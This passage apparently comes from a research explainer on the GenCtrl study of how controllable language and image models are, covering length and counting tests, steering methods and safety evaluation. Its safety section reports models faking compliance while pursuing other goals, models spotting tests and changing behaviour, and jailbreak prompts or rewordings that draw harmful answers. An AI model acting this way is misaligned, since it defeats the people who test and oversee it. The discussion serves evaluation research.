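These errors may have lowered the scores, but they can't explain much of the difference between models, because all of them were given the same prompts. The wrong average is most likely to affect requests close to 10 letters, and Qwen3-4B missed nearly all the other requests too.

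### A prompt that makes the model count

Better prompt wording can greatly affect the length of a text. In *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, Xie and Lee (2025) told models to write a numbered marker before each word, counting down from the requested length. A program then removed the markers and counted the words. The model doesn't have to keep track of the length internally, because the number of words left is always in the text it has just written.

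They asked for passages of 1 to 1,000 English words and recorded how often the length was exactly right:

| Model | Plain request | Countdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% | 72.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.9% | 94.2% |
| o4-mini | 41.6% | 51.2% |

The GenCtrl study also tested Qwen3-4B, but its string-length prompts rule out a countdown by requiring the model to write only the string. To allow a countdown, a user would have to change both the prompt and the measuring function, which would otherwise count the countdown markers as part of the string.

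Xie and Lee's results don't show that a countdown would let Qwen3-4B produce the five string lengths it missed, because the two tasks are too different. They counted words, and most of their texts were far longer than ten characters. Short texts were easier even without the countdown. Qwen3-4B exactly matched the length of a one-sentence news summary 52.8 percent of the time with the plain request and 83.7 percent with the countdown. But the results do show that a model can fail almost every time with one prompt and succeed half the time with another.

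The countdown doesn't help every model. With it, o4-mini hit the exact length more often, but its average miss rose from 4 to 48 percent of the requested length because it sometimes refused or stopped after a few markers. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried the countdown on an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, with lengths in tokens instead of words. The average miss was 141 percent of the requested length with the countdown and 71 percent with a plain request.

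The countdown can also lower quality. When GPT-4.1 used one to answer general questions, another model rated its answers almost a point lower, at 4.06 out of 10. The score rose to 5.33 when GPT-4.1 first drafted an answer freely and then wrote a countdown version, but fewer answers had exactly the right length.

### Time to reason

Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, so they could draft a text, count the words and revise it before the user sees anything. Models had little opportunity to do this in the study. In the runs with random decoding, Cheng and colleagues limited each output to 100 tokens, and the printed conversations with Qwen3-4B contain no reasoning.

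*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 language models, some with reasoning and some without, on 360 writing tasks in English and Chinese, including summaries, stories and answers to questions. Each task had ten target lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese), and the prompts asked for exactly, at most or at least the target length.

Their score for exact length runs from 0 to 100 and depends on the relative error, d, which is negative if the text is too short:

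score = 100 · e^(5d) if d < 0,  100 · e^(−2d) if d ≥ 0

A text that is 10 percent too short scores 61, and one that is 10 percent too long scores 82. The formula takes off fewer points for excess length because the user can cut the text.

Of the 26 models, 23 scored below 60. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored highest, at 75.4, and missed the requested length by an average of 13 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also used reasoning, came next with 61.3 and 60.0. Models generally followed short lengths much better than long ones, and o3-mini scored above 80 at every length up to 128 words. Upper limits were also easier to follow, and 19 models scored above 90 on them.

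Reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem, though. Qwen3-32B scored 57.6 without it and 57.8 with it, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly worse with it. Xie and Lee found that, with a plain request, reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's share of exact hits only from 0.6 to 1.8 percent and increased its average miss to 16 times the requested length. So the small model in the GenCtrl study might not have done better with reasoning.

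Newer models still have trouble with exact lengths, at least in tokens. Zhang, Yang and colleagues adapted the LIFEBench tasks to lengths of 32 to 1,024 tokens. Reasoning raised the score of GPT-5.4 from 37.4 to 47.8 and that of Claude Opus 4.6 from 35.5 to 53.2, the highest among the commercial models. These scores aren't comparable with the original LIFEBench scores. A request for 300 tokens has the same weakness as a request for 25.65 percent formality, because each model divides text into tokens in its own way and people rarely measure length in tokens, so the low scores don't show that the same models would miss a request for 300 words by as much.

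*MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, covers still newer models. It capped each planning brief at 3,000 words and cut off anything longer. GPT-6 Astra, at its medium setting, never exceeded the cap in 50 briefs, the longest of which was 2,504 words. Its briefs ran to about 7,100 words without a cap, so it must have been adjusting to the limit. Claude Fable 5.1 went over in 39 of 50 briefs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash went over in all 30, typically writing about 5,200 words. If all of these models had the same instructions, recent models differ widely even in how well they keep to an upper limit, which is the easier kind of request.

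### Counting objects in newer image generators

The image generators in the study were weak by today's standards. *DraCo* (2025) reports that SDXL scores 0.39 out of 1 for counting and 0.15 for position on GenEval, a common benchmark. The benchmark's prompts are easy and never ask for more than four of the same object. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that overall GenEval scores have risen from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90 for recent models.

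Some of the remaining errors on GenEval come from the benchmark's object detector rather than the image models. *EPIC* (2026) describes a check of 41 pictures that the detector had rejected for having the wrong number of objects. GPT-5.5 judged 35 of them correct, including a picture of three apples in which the detector had found only two. GPT-5.5 can make mistakes too, but the result adds to the doubts about the detector used in the GenCtrl study. A harder successor, GenEval 2, addresses both problems. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) describes it as having 800 prompts with 3 to 10 elements each.

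Larger numbers are still difficult. In *NumBench*, Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026) asked nine systems for pictures of 1 to 100 objects, using 1,600 kinds of object across the test. Their basic score is 1 minus the relative error, with a minimum of 0, so a picture with 15 dogs instead of 20 scores 0.75.

When asked for 1 to 25 objects of one kind, SDXL scored 0.602 and FLUX.2 dev, a much newer model, scored 0.608, so both missed the requested number by roughly 40 percent on average. For 76 to 100 objects, the scores fell to about 0.1. Five commercial systems also did badly on the largest numbers, although some of their pictures are old. OpenAI's date from early 2025, when ChatGPT still used DALL-E 3.

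Wadhwa and colleagues used three detectors to count objects and checked the results against people's counts for 14,400 pictures. The correlation between the detectors' and people's counts was above 0.8 for requests of up to 50 objects, but only about 0.4 for requests above 75. The low scores for up to 50 objects are therefore fairly trustworthy, while those for the largest numbers may partly reflect the difficulty of counting.

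They also propose a reason why errors grow so quickly. Suppose a picture has room for M separate objects, and the model places each of n objects in one of these spots at random. If two land in the same spot, they merge into one. The expected number of visible objects is:

M · (1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ)

With 100 spots, an average of 0.1 objects go missing when 5 are requested, 1.8 when 20 are requested and 10.5 when 50 are requested. The share of missing objects rises from 2 to 21 percent. Real image generators don't place objects at random, and this model can't explain pictures with too many objects. But it would produce the kind of error that FLUX-s probably made in the GenCtrl study, where counts fall further short as requests get larger.

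It also suggests asking for the objects in a grid, where they should collide less often. Prompts that asked for a grid scored 0.45 on average, compared with 0.32 for a random arrangement and 0.31 for a natural scene, on a version of the score that gives less weight to uncertain detections. The GenCtrl prompt "White background. 7 dogs." doesn't mention an arrangement, so asking for a grid might have given better counts from the same models.

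### Rewriting the prompt or drawing with code

GenOlympiad tests the newest image generators on 801 prompts chosen for their difficulty. Its category for quantity and precision covers large numbers of objects, exact angles and readings on instruments such as rulers. A picture passes only if it meets every hard condition in the prompt, though a second score gives partial credit. Hu and colleagues leave out pictures in which their program can't locate the objects reliably.

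The table shows the results for quantity and precision, out of 100, including those for FLUX.1 schnell and FLUX.1 dev (called FLUX-s and FLUX-d in the study).

| System | All conditions met | With partial credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX.1 schnell | 3.2 | 7.0 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 3.3 | 9.7 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 13.2 | 25.0 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 17.1 | 27.0 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.3 | 40.8 |
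| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.8 | 54.0 |

The newer image generators do several times better than the FLUX models but still fail most of these prompts. Hu and colleagues chose prompts at the limit of what such models can do, so the newer generators may still be able to draw seven dogs.

The last two rows show how much the results depend on the set-up around the image generator. In one of them, a language model rewrote each prompt before GPT-Image-2.5 drew the picture. This raised the share of pictures that met every condition from 14.9 to 33.0 percent across all nine categories. The largest gain was on prompts that require a calculation, such as a picture of 23 dice that add up to 131, where the share rose from 6.5 to 55.8 percent. The language model can probably work out the numbers on the dice first, so the image generator only has to draw them.

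But rewriting is no more dependable than the other remedies. A different rewriting model, PromptEnhancer-32B, improved results very little overall, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rewriting lowered the share for spatial prompts from 18.4 to 12.5 percent. Cheng and colleagues also reported effects that vary with the model and the task.

GPT-6 Astra did best on quantity by writing a program that draws the picture. A program can repeat an instruction exactly 35 times, so the model doesn't need to keep count while it draws. But the pictures were less attractive, and this method would be little help to a user who wants a realistic photograph of 35 dogs.

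Rewriting prompts also makes it harder to compare newer results with the study's. In the GenEval test for *Lens* (2026), a language model rewrites each short prompt to make it easier to draw, following instructions to keep every number, colour and position. The score therefore reflects both models, whereas Cheng and colleagues gave their short prompts directly to the image generators.

### Would a frontier model pass?

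None of these newer tests covers formality, colour saturation, strings of 1 to 10 characters or the choice between even and odd numbers. They also don't check whether a result holds after dozens of different conversation openings. A frontier model could probably easily produce an even or odd number when asked, but the only way to find out whether it succeeds from every opening is to run GenCtrl on it.

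Repeating the tests on one of today's larger models would not require access to its internals. Any reasoning or tool use would count as part of the model, and the measuring function would be applied only to the final answer. But the published library loads models from the user's computer or from Hugging Face, so testing a model that runs only on its developer's servers would need some extra programming. With the original sample sizes, the four language tasks would take 40,626 conversations for each type of prompt.

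If the developer didn't offer greedy decoding, the run would need more conversations. For string length, the total would rise from 610 to 12,444.

Even a very accurate model could fall short of full coverage. Suppose a model gives the right string length in 99 percent of conversations, its mistakes are independent, and no other request produces a missing length. Its average coverage would then be 0.54, barely higher than Qwen3-4B's 0.50 in the study. At 99.9 percent accuracy, average coverage would be 0.94, but the chance of covering all ten lengths would be 54 percent.

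## How else have researchers tested or improved control over generative models?

Researchers defined reachable outputs and controllability for language models in 2023, more than two years before GenCtrl. Cheng and colleagues describe GenCtrl as, to the best of their knowledge, "the first formal language to characterize the operational boundaries of generative model control". That claim is too strong for the definitions, but the method of sampling ordinary requests from many starting contexts is new. Other researchers have measured what else changes in a text when a user asks for one change, or have tried to correct a model by intervening in its internal processing while it runs.

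### Steering a chatbot to any meaning

In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) asked whether a user can steer a chatbot to any meaningful sentence. They believed they were the first to define controllability for language models. They excluded gibberish, which makes up almost all possible strings of tokens, and counted a sentence as meaningful if someone could assemble it from pieces of text on the internet. Under their first definition, a model is controllable if every meaningful sentence has a starting input that almost certainly leads to it in a limited number of steps.

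Their theorems cover a simplified chat in which the user and the model take turns writing single tokens. The last ℓ tokens are controllable if the user can bring about any ending of that length, whatever the text so far. The user writes half of this ending, so the hard part is getting the model to write the other half. This is possible only if, for any recent tokens and any next token, some earlier text makes the model write that next token.

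The condition that guarantees controllability is much stricter. With the rest of the text fixed, each possible choice of one particular token must produce a different next token, and together these choices must produce every possible next token. A real model under greedy decoding is unlikely to meet this condition, because changing a single word often doesn't change the most probable next word.

Soatto and colleagues assume a similar one-to-one relationship between meanings to conclude that today's chatbots are controllable. They call this assumption the "most fragile element" of their analysis and say that testing it is not feasible. Their experiments test whether language models can judge which of two answers people prefer, which bears on the definition of meaning, but none of them steers a model towards a target. Cheng and colleagues cite the paper and object that such theories often rest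 on impractical assumptions, which is fair in this case.

### Searching for the magic word

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) took an approach much closer to GenCtrl's. They describe a language model using an initial state, a control input, a readout map and a reachable output set, all of which reappear in GenCtrl. Cheng and colleagues don't list the paper in their bibliography.

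In this version, the user places a short prompt in front of a fixed text. Suppose the text is "The sky is" and the target is "green". The target is reachable if some prompt makes "green" the model's next word under greedy decoding. For tests on real models, Bhargava and colleagues draw pairs of a fixed text x₀ and a target y from a dataset. They call the model k-ε controllable on that dataset if

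P(y is not in Rᵏ(x₀)) ≤ ε

where Rᵏ(x₀) contains every output that a prompt of at most k tokens can produce.

They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b on passages from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each pair, a program built prompts of one to three tokens. If those failed, it searched for prompts of 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens, using the model's gradients to estimate how replacing a token would change the probability of the target.

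The search could get all three models to produce the real next word of the passage more than 97 percent of the time, using at most ten tokens. It succeeded at least 85 percent of the time when the target was among the 75 words to which the model assigned the highest probability. When targets were drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary, from the most to the least likely, it succeeded 46 percent of the time in Falcon-7b. In some cases, four tokens or fewer were enough to turn one of the least likely words into the most likely one.

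These figures are lower limits, because a better search might have found prompts for the remaining targets. To show that some outputs really are out of reach, Bhargava and colleagues proved a theorem about self-attention, the part of a language model in which tokens exchange information. It splits what a self-attention layer would output for the fixed text alone into a part that points towards the desired output and a part at right angles to it. The prompt has to cancel the second part, Y⊥. Each prompt token can contribute only a limited amount, γ, which depends on the layer's weights and the fixed text. The desired output is therefore unreachable if

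‖Y⊥‖ > kγ

For example, if Y⊥ is 11.5 times as long as γ, no prompt of up to 11 tokens can work, but the theorem doesn't rule out longer ones. It covers only a single layer, so it can't show which of the missing words in the experiments were truly unreachable.

### Prompts that bring out bad behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, study average behaviour instead of particular outputs. They assume every sentence has a score from −1 to +1 for a behaviour such as politeness, and ask how far a prompt can lower the average score of what the model writes next.

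Their main assumption is that the model is a mixture of a badly behaved component, with weight α, and a well-behaved one, with weight 1 − α. The badly behaved component has an average score of at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt. The two components also have to be distinguishable. In text from the badly behaved one, each further sentence must on average give at least a certain amount of evidence, β, about which component wrote it. If so, there is a prompt that brings the average score of the whole model below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

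(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The theorem holds for any α above zero, however small. Because α appears only in a logarithm, making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9/β sentences to the prompt. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20 for Llama models, which would mean 0.3 to 1.4 extra sentences. They couldn't extract the bad component from a real model, so they based these estimates on stand-ins fine-tuned to behave badly.

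They also show that if the conversation opens with text that encourages good behaviour, the prompt has to be longer, by an amount proportional to the length of that text. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) looks at what developers can do, and gives a limit on how well any alignment method could perform for a given base model and reward.

### One good prompt or many ordinary ones

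The high success rates in the search experiments are consistent with GenCtrl's low coverage figures. Bhargava and colleagues tested whether any prompt would work, including gibberish, while Cheng and colleagues tested what happens when a user makes a normal request and then corrects the model.

Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, according to Bhargava and colleagues, so there are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible ten-token prompts. If one in a million produced the target, a random sample of 204 prompts, the number GenCtrl uses for formality, would have a 0.02 percent chance of containing one that works. A search guided by gradients has a much better chance of finding one, but it needs access to the model's internals and a new run for each text and target.

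A successful search proves that the target is reachable from that text, but a failed one proves little. With GenCtrl, a value that never appears in a large sample from one context may still be reachable, but probably by few requests like those tested. Someone who wants to know what an ordinary user will get needs this sampling evidence. Neither a sample of ordinary requests nor a failed search is enough to rule out an output altogether.

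The methods also treat starting contexts differently. Suppose 97 of 100 targets are reachable from every starting text and the other three from none. Average reachability over all pairs of text and target is then 97 percent. The average would be the same if each target were reachable from 97 percent of starting texts. Under GenCtrl's definition, with α = 0.1, the controllable set would contain 97 targets in the first case and all 100 in the second.

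### What else changes in the text

Each of GenCtrl's experiments measures one property, so a model that reached the requested formality would get the same score even if it also made the text twice as long. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measure such side effects in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* by asking models to rewrite existing texts.

They score each text on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. All four scores come from fixed rules instead of a neural network, so errors in the result are less likely to come from the scoring. Formality, for instance, depends on the mix of parts of speech. Each score runs from 0 to 1, which makes every text a point in a four-dimensional space. A request is a move from the original text, z₀, to a target, z*, and the model's version is at ẑ. The steering error is the distance between ẑ and z*.

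Chang and colleagues then split this error into two parts. Miscalibration is the part along the requested direction, divided by the length of the requested move. Orthogonality, their measure of side effects, is the part perpendicular to that direction, divided by the length of the move the model actually made.

Suppose a text scores 0.3 for both difficulty and formality, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.7 with the same formality. The model's rewrite scores 0.65 for difficulty and 0.6 for formality. The steering error is √(0.05² + 0.3²) = 0.30. Miscalibration is 0.05/0.4 = 0.125, but orthogonality is 0.3/0.46 = 0.65. A GenCtrl run that measured only difficulty, with its usual tolerance of 0.1, would count this as reaching the target.

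The main test pairs each of 64 texts with 32 goals, for a total of 2,048 requests. Every request changes three of the four properties, using words such as "slightly more formal" or "much shorter" instead of percentages. Llama3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing levels at random. GPT-4.1 did slightly better, at 0.429. Larger models were better calibrated, but side effects hardly improved. Llama3.3-70B had the fewest side effects, but its median orthogonality was still 0.718.

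Chang and colleagues found that the properties tended to change together. When they asked Llama3.3-70B to make a text harder to read, it also made the text more formal. Its error was 0.404 when the user wanted difficulty and formality to change in the same direction, and 0.535 when the user wanted opposite directions. This is a mild example, from a real model, of two properties being easier to control separately than together.

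More detailed prompts improved calibration, but side effects stayed severe. Generating several versions and keeping the best one helped more. With four attempts, the small Llama3.1-8B reached an error of 0.404, lower than any of the larger models reached with one. So the model could produce good versions but rarely did. Each further doubling of attempts lowered the error by at most 0.031. The method also requires a program that can score every version.

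Finally, Chang and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for outputs that kept the steering error small. They used a simpler test that covered only difficulty and formality, with a request to change one of them. The table gives averages, and lower is better.

| Llama3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
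| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce the whole error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training cut the error by more than half, entirely through better calibration. Side effects were slightly worse after training, but the comparison favors the untrained model. It had returned the original text unchanged for 13 percent of requests, which avoids side effects but doesn't make the requested change.

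Chang and colleagues also report that training almost closed the gap in side effects between requests to move both properties in the same direction and requests to move them in opposite directions. They take this as a sign that the model had learned to control the two independently, but the gap closed mainly because side effects got worse for the easier, same-direction requests. Orthogonality, where lower is better, rose from 0.216 to 0.322 for those requests and barely changed for opposite-direction requests, from 0.330 to 0.317.

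This test complements GenCtrl. It gives each model one turn per request and reports typical errors, but it doesn't estimate which combinations of properties the model can reach. GenCtrl can reveal values that a model never produces, while this test can measure the typical errors when a model is asked for other values.

### A thermostat inside the model

These tests all prompt or train the model. Researchers can also change its internal state while it generates text. Each layer of a language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which feed into the next layer. Activation steering adds a correction to these numbers without changing the model's weights.

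Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a generative model as nested processes in which information moves between tokens, between layers, between steps of writing, and between exchanges with the user. GenCtrl's experiments cover only the outermost process, the conversation. Amo Alonso and Pavone present a feedback controller for the layers that works like a thermostat with an upper and a lower limit.

The controller's sensor estimates a feature of the text, such as how negative it is, from the activations h:

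ζ = W·h + b

Researchers find W and b beforehand by fitting this formula to examples with known labels. The user then chooses an allowed band from ζ_min to ζ_max. After each layer, the controller takes a reading and adds a correction, u:

- If ζ is above the band, u = (ζ_max − ζ) · W/‖W‖².
- If ζ is below the band, u = (ζ_min − ζ) · W/‖W‖².
- If ζ is inside the band, u = 0.

Suppose there are only two activations, h = (2, 1), with W = (3, 4), b = 0 and an upper limit of 5. The reading is 3·2 + 4·1 = 10, which is 5 too high. Since ‖W‖² = 25, the correction is −5 · (3, 4)/25 = (−0.6, −0.8). This changes the activations to (1.4, 0.2) and lowers the reading to 5.

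This is the smallest correction that works, because only movement along W changes the reading, and part of a push in any other direction would have no effect. The correction here has a length of 1, whereas changing only the first number would take a push of 1.67. Simpler steering methods add the same vector every time, even when the text is already what the user wants.

The rule guarantees that the sensor's reading is inside the band after the correction, but it guarantees nothing about the finished text. The sensor depends on a weighted sum of the activations being able to capture the feature, and it may be inaccurate on text unlike its training examples. Later layers change the activations again, so the controller repeats the correction at each one. It chooses the smallest correction for each layer separately, and these may not be the best combination for all layers together. Amo Alonso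 and Pavone identify coordinating the corrections as the next step.

On a sentiment benchmark, the controller made text from Llama-3-8B less negative while keeping it about as natural as before. In the Libero simulator, it slowed down a robot run by the model π0.5 without lowering the robot's success rate. In both cases, the controller pushed a feature in one direction. GenCtrl's formality task is more demanding because the user can ask for any level of formality.

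Several GenCtrl researchers had already worked on controlling models through their internal activations. Emily Cheng, Marco Baroni and Amo Alonso wrote a 2024 workshop paper called *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*. Four of the six Apple-affiliated researchers on GenCtrl also co-wrote *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2025), which GenCtrl cites as an example of steering. Activation transport learns how to shift activations typical of one kind of output towards those typical of another, and it works on both language models and image generators.

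### Does steering work better than prompting?

Results for nine language models suggest that steering works better than prompting on some tasks and worse on others. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) compares prompting with two steering methods on 23 attributes. The steering methods are CAA, which adds a fixed vector, and CLAS, which adapts its correction to the input. The table shows some of the scores, out of 100.

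| Attribute | Prompting | CAA | CLAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal | 99.2 | 98.2 | 99.3 |
| Informal | 41.5 | 48.1 | 15.4 |
| Humour | 83.9 | 61.5 | 75.8 |
| Japanese | 94.8 | 72.2 | 92.2 |
| Toxic | 15.4 | 20.6 | 61.0 |
| Average of all 23 | 80.3 | 74.8 | 84.1 |

CLAS has the highest average, but prompting beats it on 13 of the 23 attributes. CLAS leads because of the toxic and jailbreak attributes, which involve behaviour that developers train models to refuse. Without them, prompting would average 86.8 and CLAS 84.8. All three methods were far better at making text formal than informal, which fits the formal bias that Cheng and colleagues saw with zero-shot prompts. Intervening inside the model didn't remove that bias, and CLAS did much worse than a prompt at making text informal.

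Steering one property of a text can also change others. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports experiments on diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it token by token. The method steers with internal features linked to sentiment, topic or style. Using the 20 strongest features for each direction worked best, because weaker ones increasingly affected other properties. For example, some sentiment features also changed how formal the text was.

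*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) introduces SteerScope, a set of tests for the damage steering can do to a model. It runs the same prompts through the model with and without steering and reports the difference in language quality, general abilities and safety. The ability tests cover language understanding, factual knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. SteerScope also measures how well a steering method works on new material and how much data it needs.

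### Scoring an internal method with GenCtrl

Nobody appears to have scored an internal control method with GenCtrl. Amo Alonso, who worked on GenCtrl, and Pavone discuss both controllable-set estimates and the feedback controller in *Controllable AI*, but the results they cite for the controller are about negativity, naturalness, speed and task success, not coverage.

Scoring the controller with GenCtrl would require few changes. In the formality task, the software could set the controller's band to a random level instead of putting a percentage in the prompt. It would then run the same 204 conversations from each of 61 starting contexts and calculate coverage as before, which would show whether steering reaches the informal end of the scale more reliably than a zero-shot prompt does.

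The measuring function would have to be independent of the controller's sensor, since the controller forces the sensor's reading into the band regardless of what happens to the text. The test would also need to check the quality of the writing. A formality scorer gives scores even to gibberish, so an intervention strong enough to ruin the output could still increase coverage.

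## What do the results say about AI safety?

The results provide little direct evidence about AI safety, because Cheng and colleagues tested harmless properties such as formality and string length. Their method could also estimate whether a model produces harmful outputs, but users would have to combine results across starting contexts differently and would need far more conversations.

### Two meanings of control

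In discussions of AI safety, "control" usually means people's ability to oversee, correct or stop an AI system. In the study, it means that some permitted prompt leads to a given output. A model can be controllable in one sense but not the other. SmolLM3-3B had a coverage of 0 for even and odd numbers, but anyone running it can stop it. A model that produced text at every requested formality score could still hide mistakes from the people who check its work.

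The Decoder's article on the study ends by mentioning Anthropic research in which models faked compliance with safety rules while pursuing other goals.

Missing a formality score is different from feigning compliance. When Qwen3-4B wrote a text that scored 99.64 percent instead of the requested 96.31, it probably couldn't predict which words would lower the score. Nothing suggests that it was pursuing another goal, and the measuring function showed the error at once. A model that feigns compliance produces output that looks right but may act differently when it expects nobody to check. GenCtrl uses only outputs, so a model that feigned compliance throughout the test would get the same scores as one that behaved the same way outside it.

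The Decoder also notes that models can recognise tests and change their behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026), GPT-5.2 sorted its own transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations. GenCtrl's prompts would probably be just as easy to recognise. This hardly matters when the task is to produce even numbers, but it could matter in a test for harmful outputs.

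Amo Alonso and Pavone use "control" in both senses. They informally define controllable AI as AI that reliably shows specified acceptable behaviours and avoids undesirable ones, but they also write that concern has moved from product quality to "institutional control". In their example, the US Department of Commerce ordered a major AI laboratory in June 2026 to disable two flagship models because of evidence of a possible jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The worry was that users could get outputs the developer had tried to prevent, whereas GenCtrl's experiments look for outputs that users can't get.

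### The uses that Cheng and colleagues foresee

Cheng and colleagues name four possible uses in safety and compliance, but they don't work any of them out.

Comparing control methods, such as prompting and steering, is the closest to being ready.

The software could also estimate what a model can produce under adversarial inputs, which are prompts designed to cause bad behaviour. It would draw its messages from a collection of such prompts instead of ordinary requests. The guarantee would then cover attacks like those in the collection, but not new kinds.

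GenCtrl also suggests enforcing controllability during training. This would take a lot of computation with the current method, since a single coverage score for formality requires 12,444 conversations and training adjusts the model in many small steps. The reward that Chang and colleagues used takes less computation because it scores each response separately.

A regulator could ask a company to report its estimate of which outputs its model can produce, along with the prompts, starting contexts and measuring function it used. The company would have to repeat the estimate after changing the model.

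### Safe and unsafe outputs

With the two bins that Cheng and colleagues suggest, safe and unsafe, the measuring function would be a program that recognises unsafe outputs.

With formality, users want to reach every level from every starting context. With safety, the developer wants unsafe outputs to be unreachable from every starting context. The controllable set can't show this, because it is the intersection of the reachable sets and contains only what the model can produce from all contexts:

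C = ⋂ R(x₀)

The safety question is about the union, which contains everything that the model can produce from at least one context:

D = ⋃ R(x₀)

A model passes only if "unsafe" is not in D.

If a model can produce safe outputs from all 61 sampled contexts and unsafe outputs from 60 of them, the estimated controllable set contains only "safe", just as it would for a model that never produced anything unsafe. The union of what the model can produce from each context contains both "safe" and "unsafe".

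Sampling more contexts makes the problem with the intersection worse, because "unsafe" drops out as soon as one context fails to produce it. If 90 percent of all contexts lead to unsafe outputs, the estimate from 61 contexts has a 99.8 percent chance of leaving "unsafe" out. With the union, more contexts make the test stricter. If 5 percent of all contexts lead to unsafe outputs, a sample of 61 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them, but the chance falls to 46 percent if only 1 percent do.

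Users can work out the union from the same conversations, since GenCtrl returns all of them, but Theorem 2 doesn't apply to the union because it limits only the values wrongly included in the intersection. If none of 61 contexts leads to an unsafe output, the user can conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 4.8 percent of all contexts do. Getting that figure below 1 in 1,000 would take 2,995 contexts.

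### The cost of ruling out rare outputs

Each context also needs enough conversations to reveal rare unsafe outputs. The table shows how many, calculated from the formula in Theorem 1 with two bins and δ = 0.05. If no unsafe output appears in that many conversations, the user can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the probability of an unsafe output is below the value in the first column.

| Probability of an unsafe output | Conversations from one context | From 61 contexts |
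| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 20 | 72 | 4,392 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 36,887 | 2.25 million |
| 1 in a million | 3.69 million | 225 million |

The last column is a minimum because it doesn't account for the chance of error adding up over 61 contexts. However, the formula also guards against missing the safe bin, which doesn't matter here, and removing that safeguard lowers the numbers by about 19 percent.

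The program that recognises unsafe outputs must also be very accurate. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 safe outputs, 3.69 million conversations would produce about 369 false alarms. People could check those by hand, but they wouldn't see the unsafe outputs the program missed.

A user who only wants to know the overall rate of harm should draw a new context for every conversation. If 12,444 conversations, each from a different context, contained nothing unsafe, the overall rate would be below about 1 in 4,150, with 95 percent confidence. Running 204 conversations from each of 61 contexts takes as many conversations but can't support that conclusion, because it leaves open what happens in nearly 5 percent of contexts.

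Rare outputs matter because people use these models so much. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) says that language models receive billions of queries a day. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 1,000 times a day.

Greedy decoding, which GenCtrl's main experiments use, can hide such failures. Angell and colleagues tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of them. When they sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent of the requests. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0 to 27.1 percent. A safety test therefore has to use the same decoding method as the finished product.

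### People who search for bad prompts

Even a very large random sample of prompts gives little evidence of what an attacker could do by searching for prompts that work. A sample of 36,887 would probably miss a kind of prompt that makes up only one in a million. A guided search like that of Bhargava and colleagues might find one, and the attacker could then reuse or publish it.

Ordinary rewording is sometimes enough to get a harmful answer from a model. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rephrase 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, they estimated it at 5 in a trillion for the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 for the most harmful rewording. Someone who sent that rewording 1,000 times would have a 78 percent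 chance of getting at least one harmful answer, a risk that testing only the original wording would not have revealed.

### Estimating rare harm with fewer samples

Ordinary sampling also can't show how rare an unseen output is. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that a sample will almost always contain no examples of an output whose probability is far below 1 divided by the sample size. The sample looks the same whether that probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Several newer methods try to overcome this limit.

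Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculate limits on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. They start with a standard statistical method from 1934, the Clopper-Pearson interval. After m harmless answers, it gives these limits:

0 ≤ probability of harm ≤ 1 − (δ/2)^(1/m)

Solving the upper limit for m gives the same formula as Theorem 1 with two bins, so GenCtrl needs the same number of samples as the older method for this purpose.

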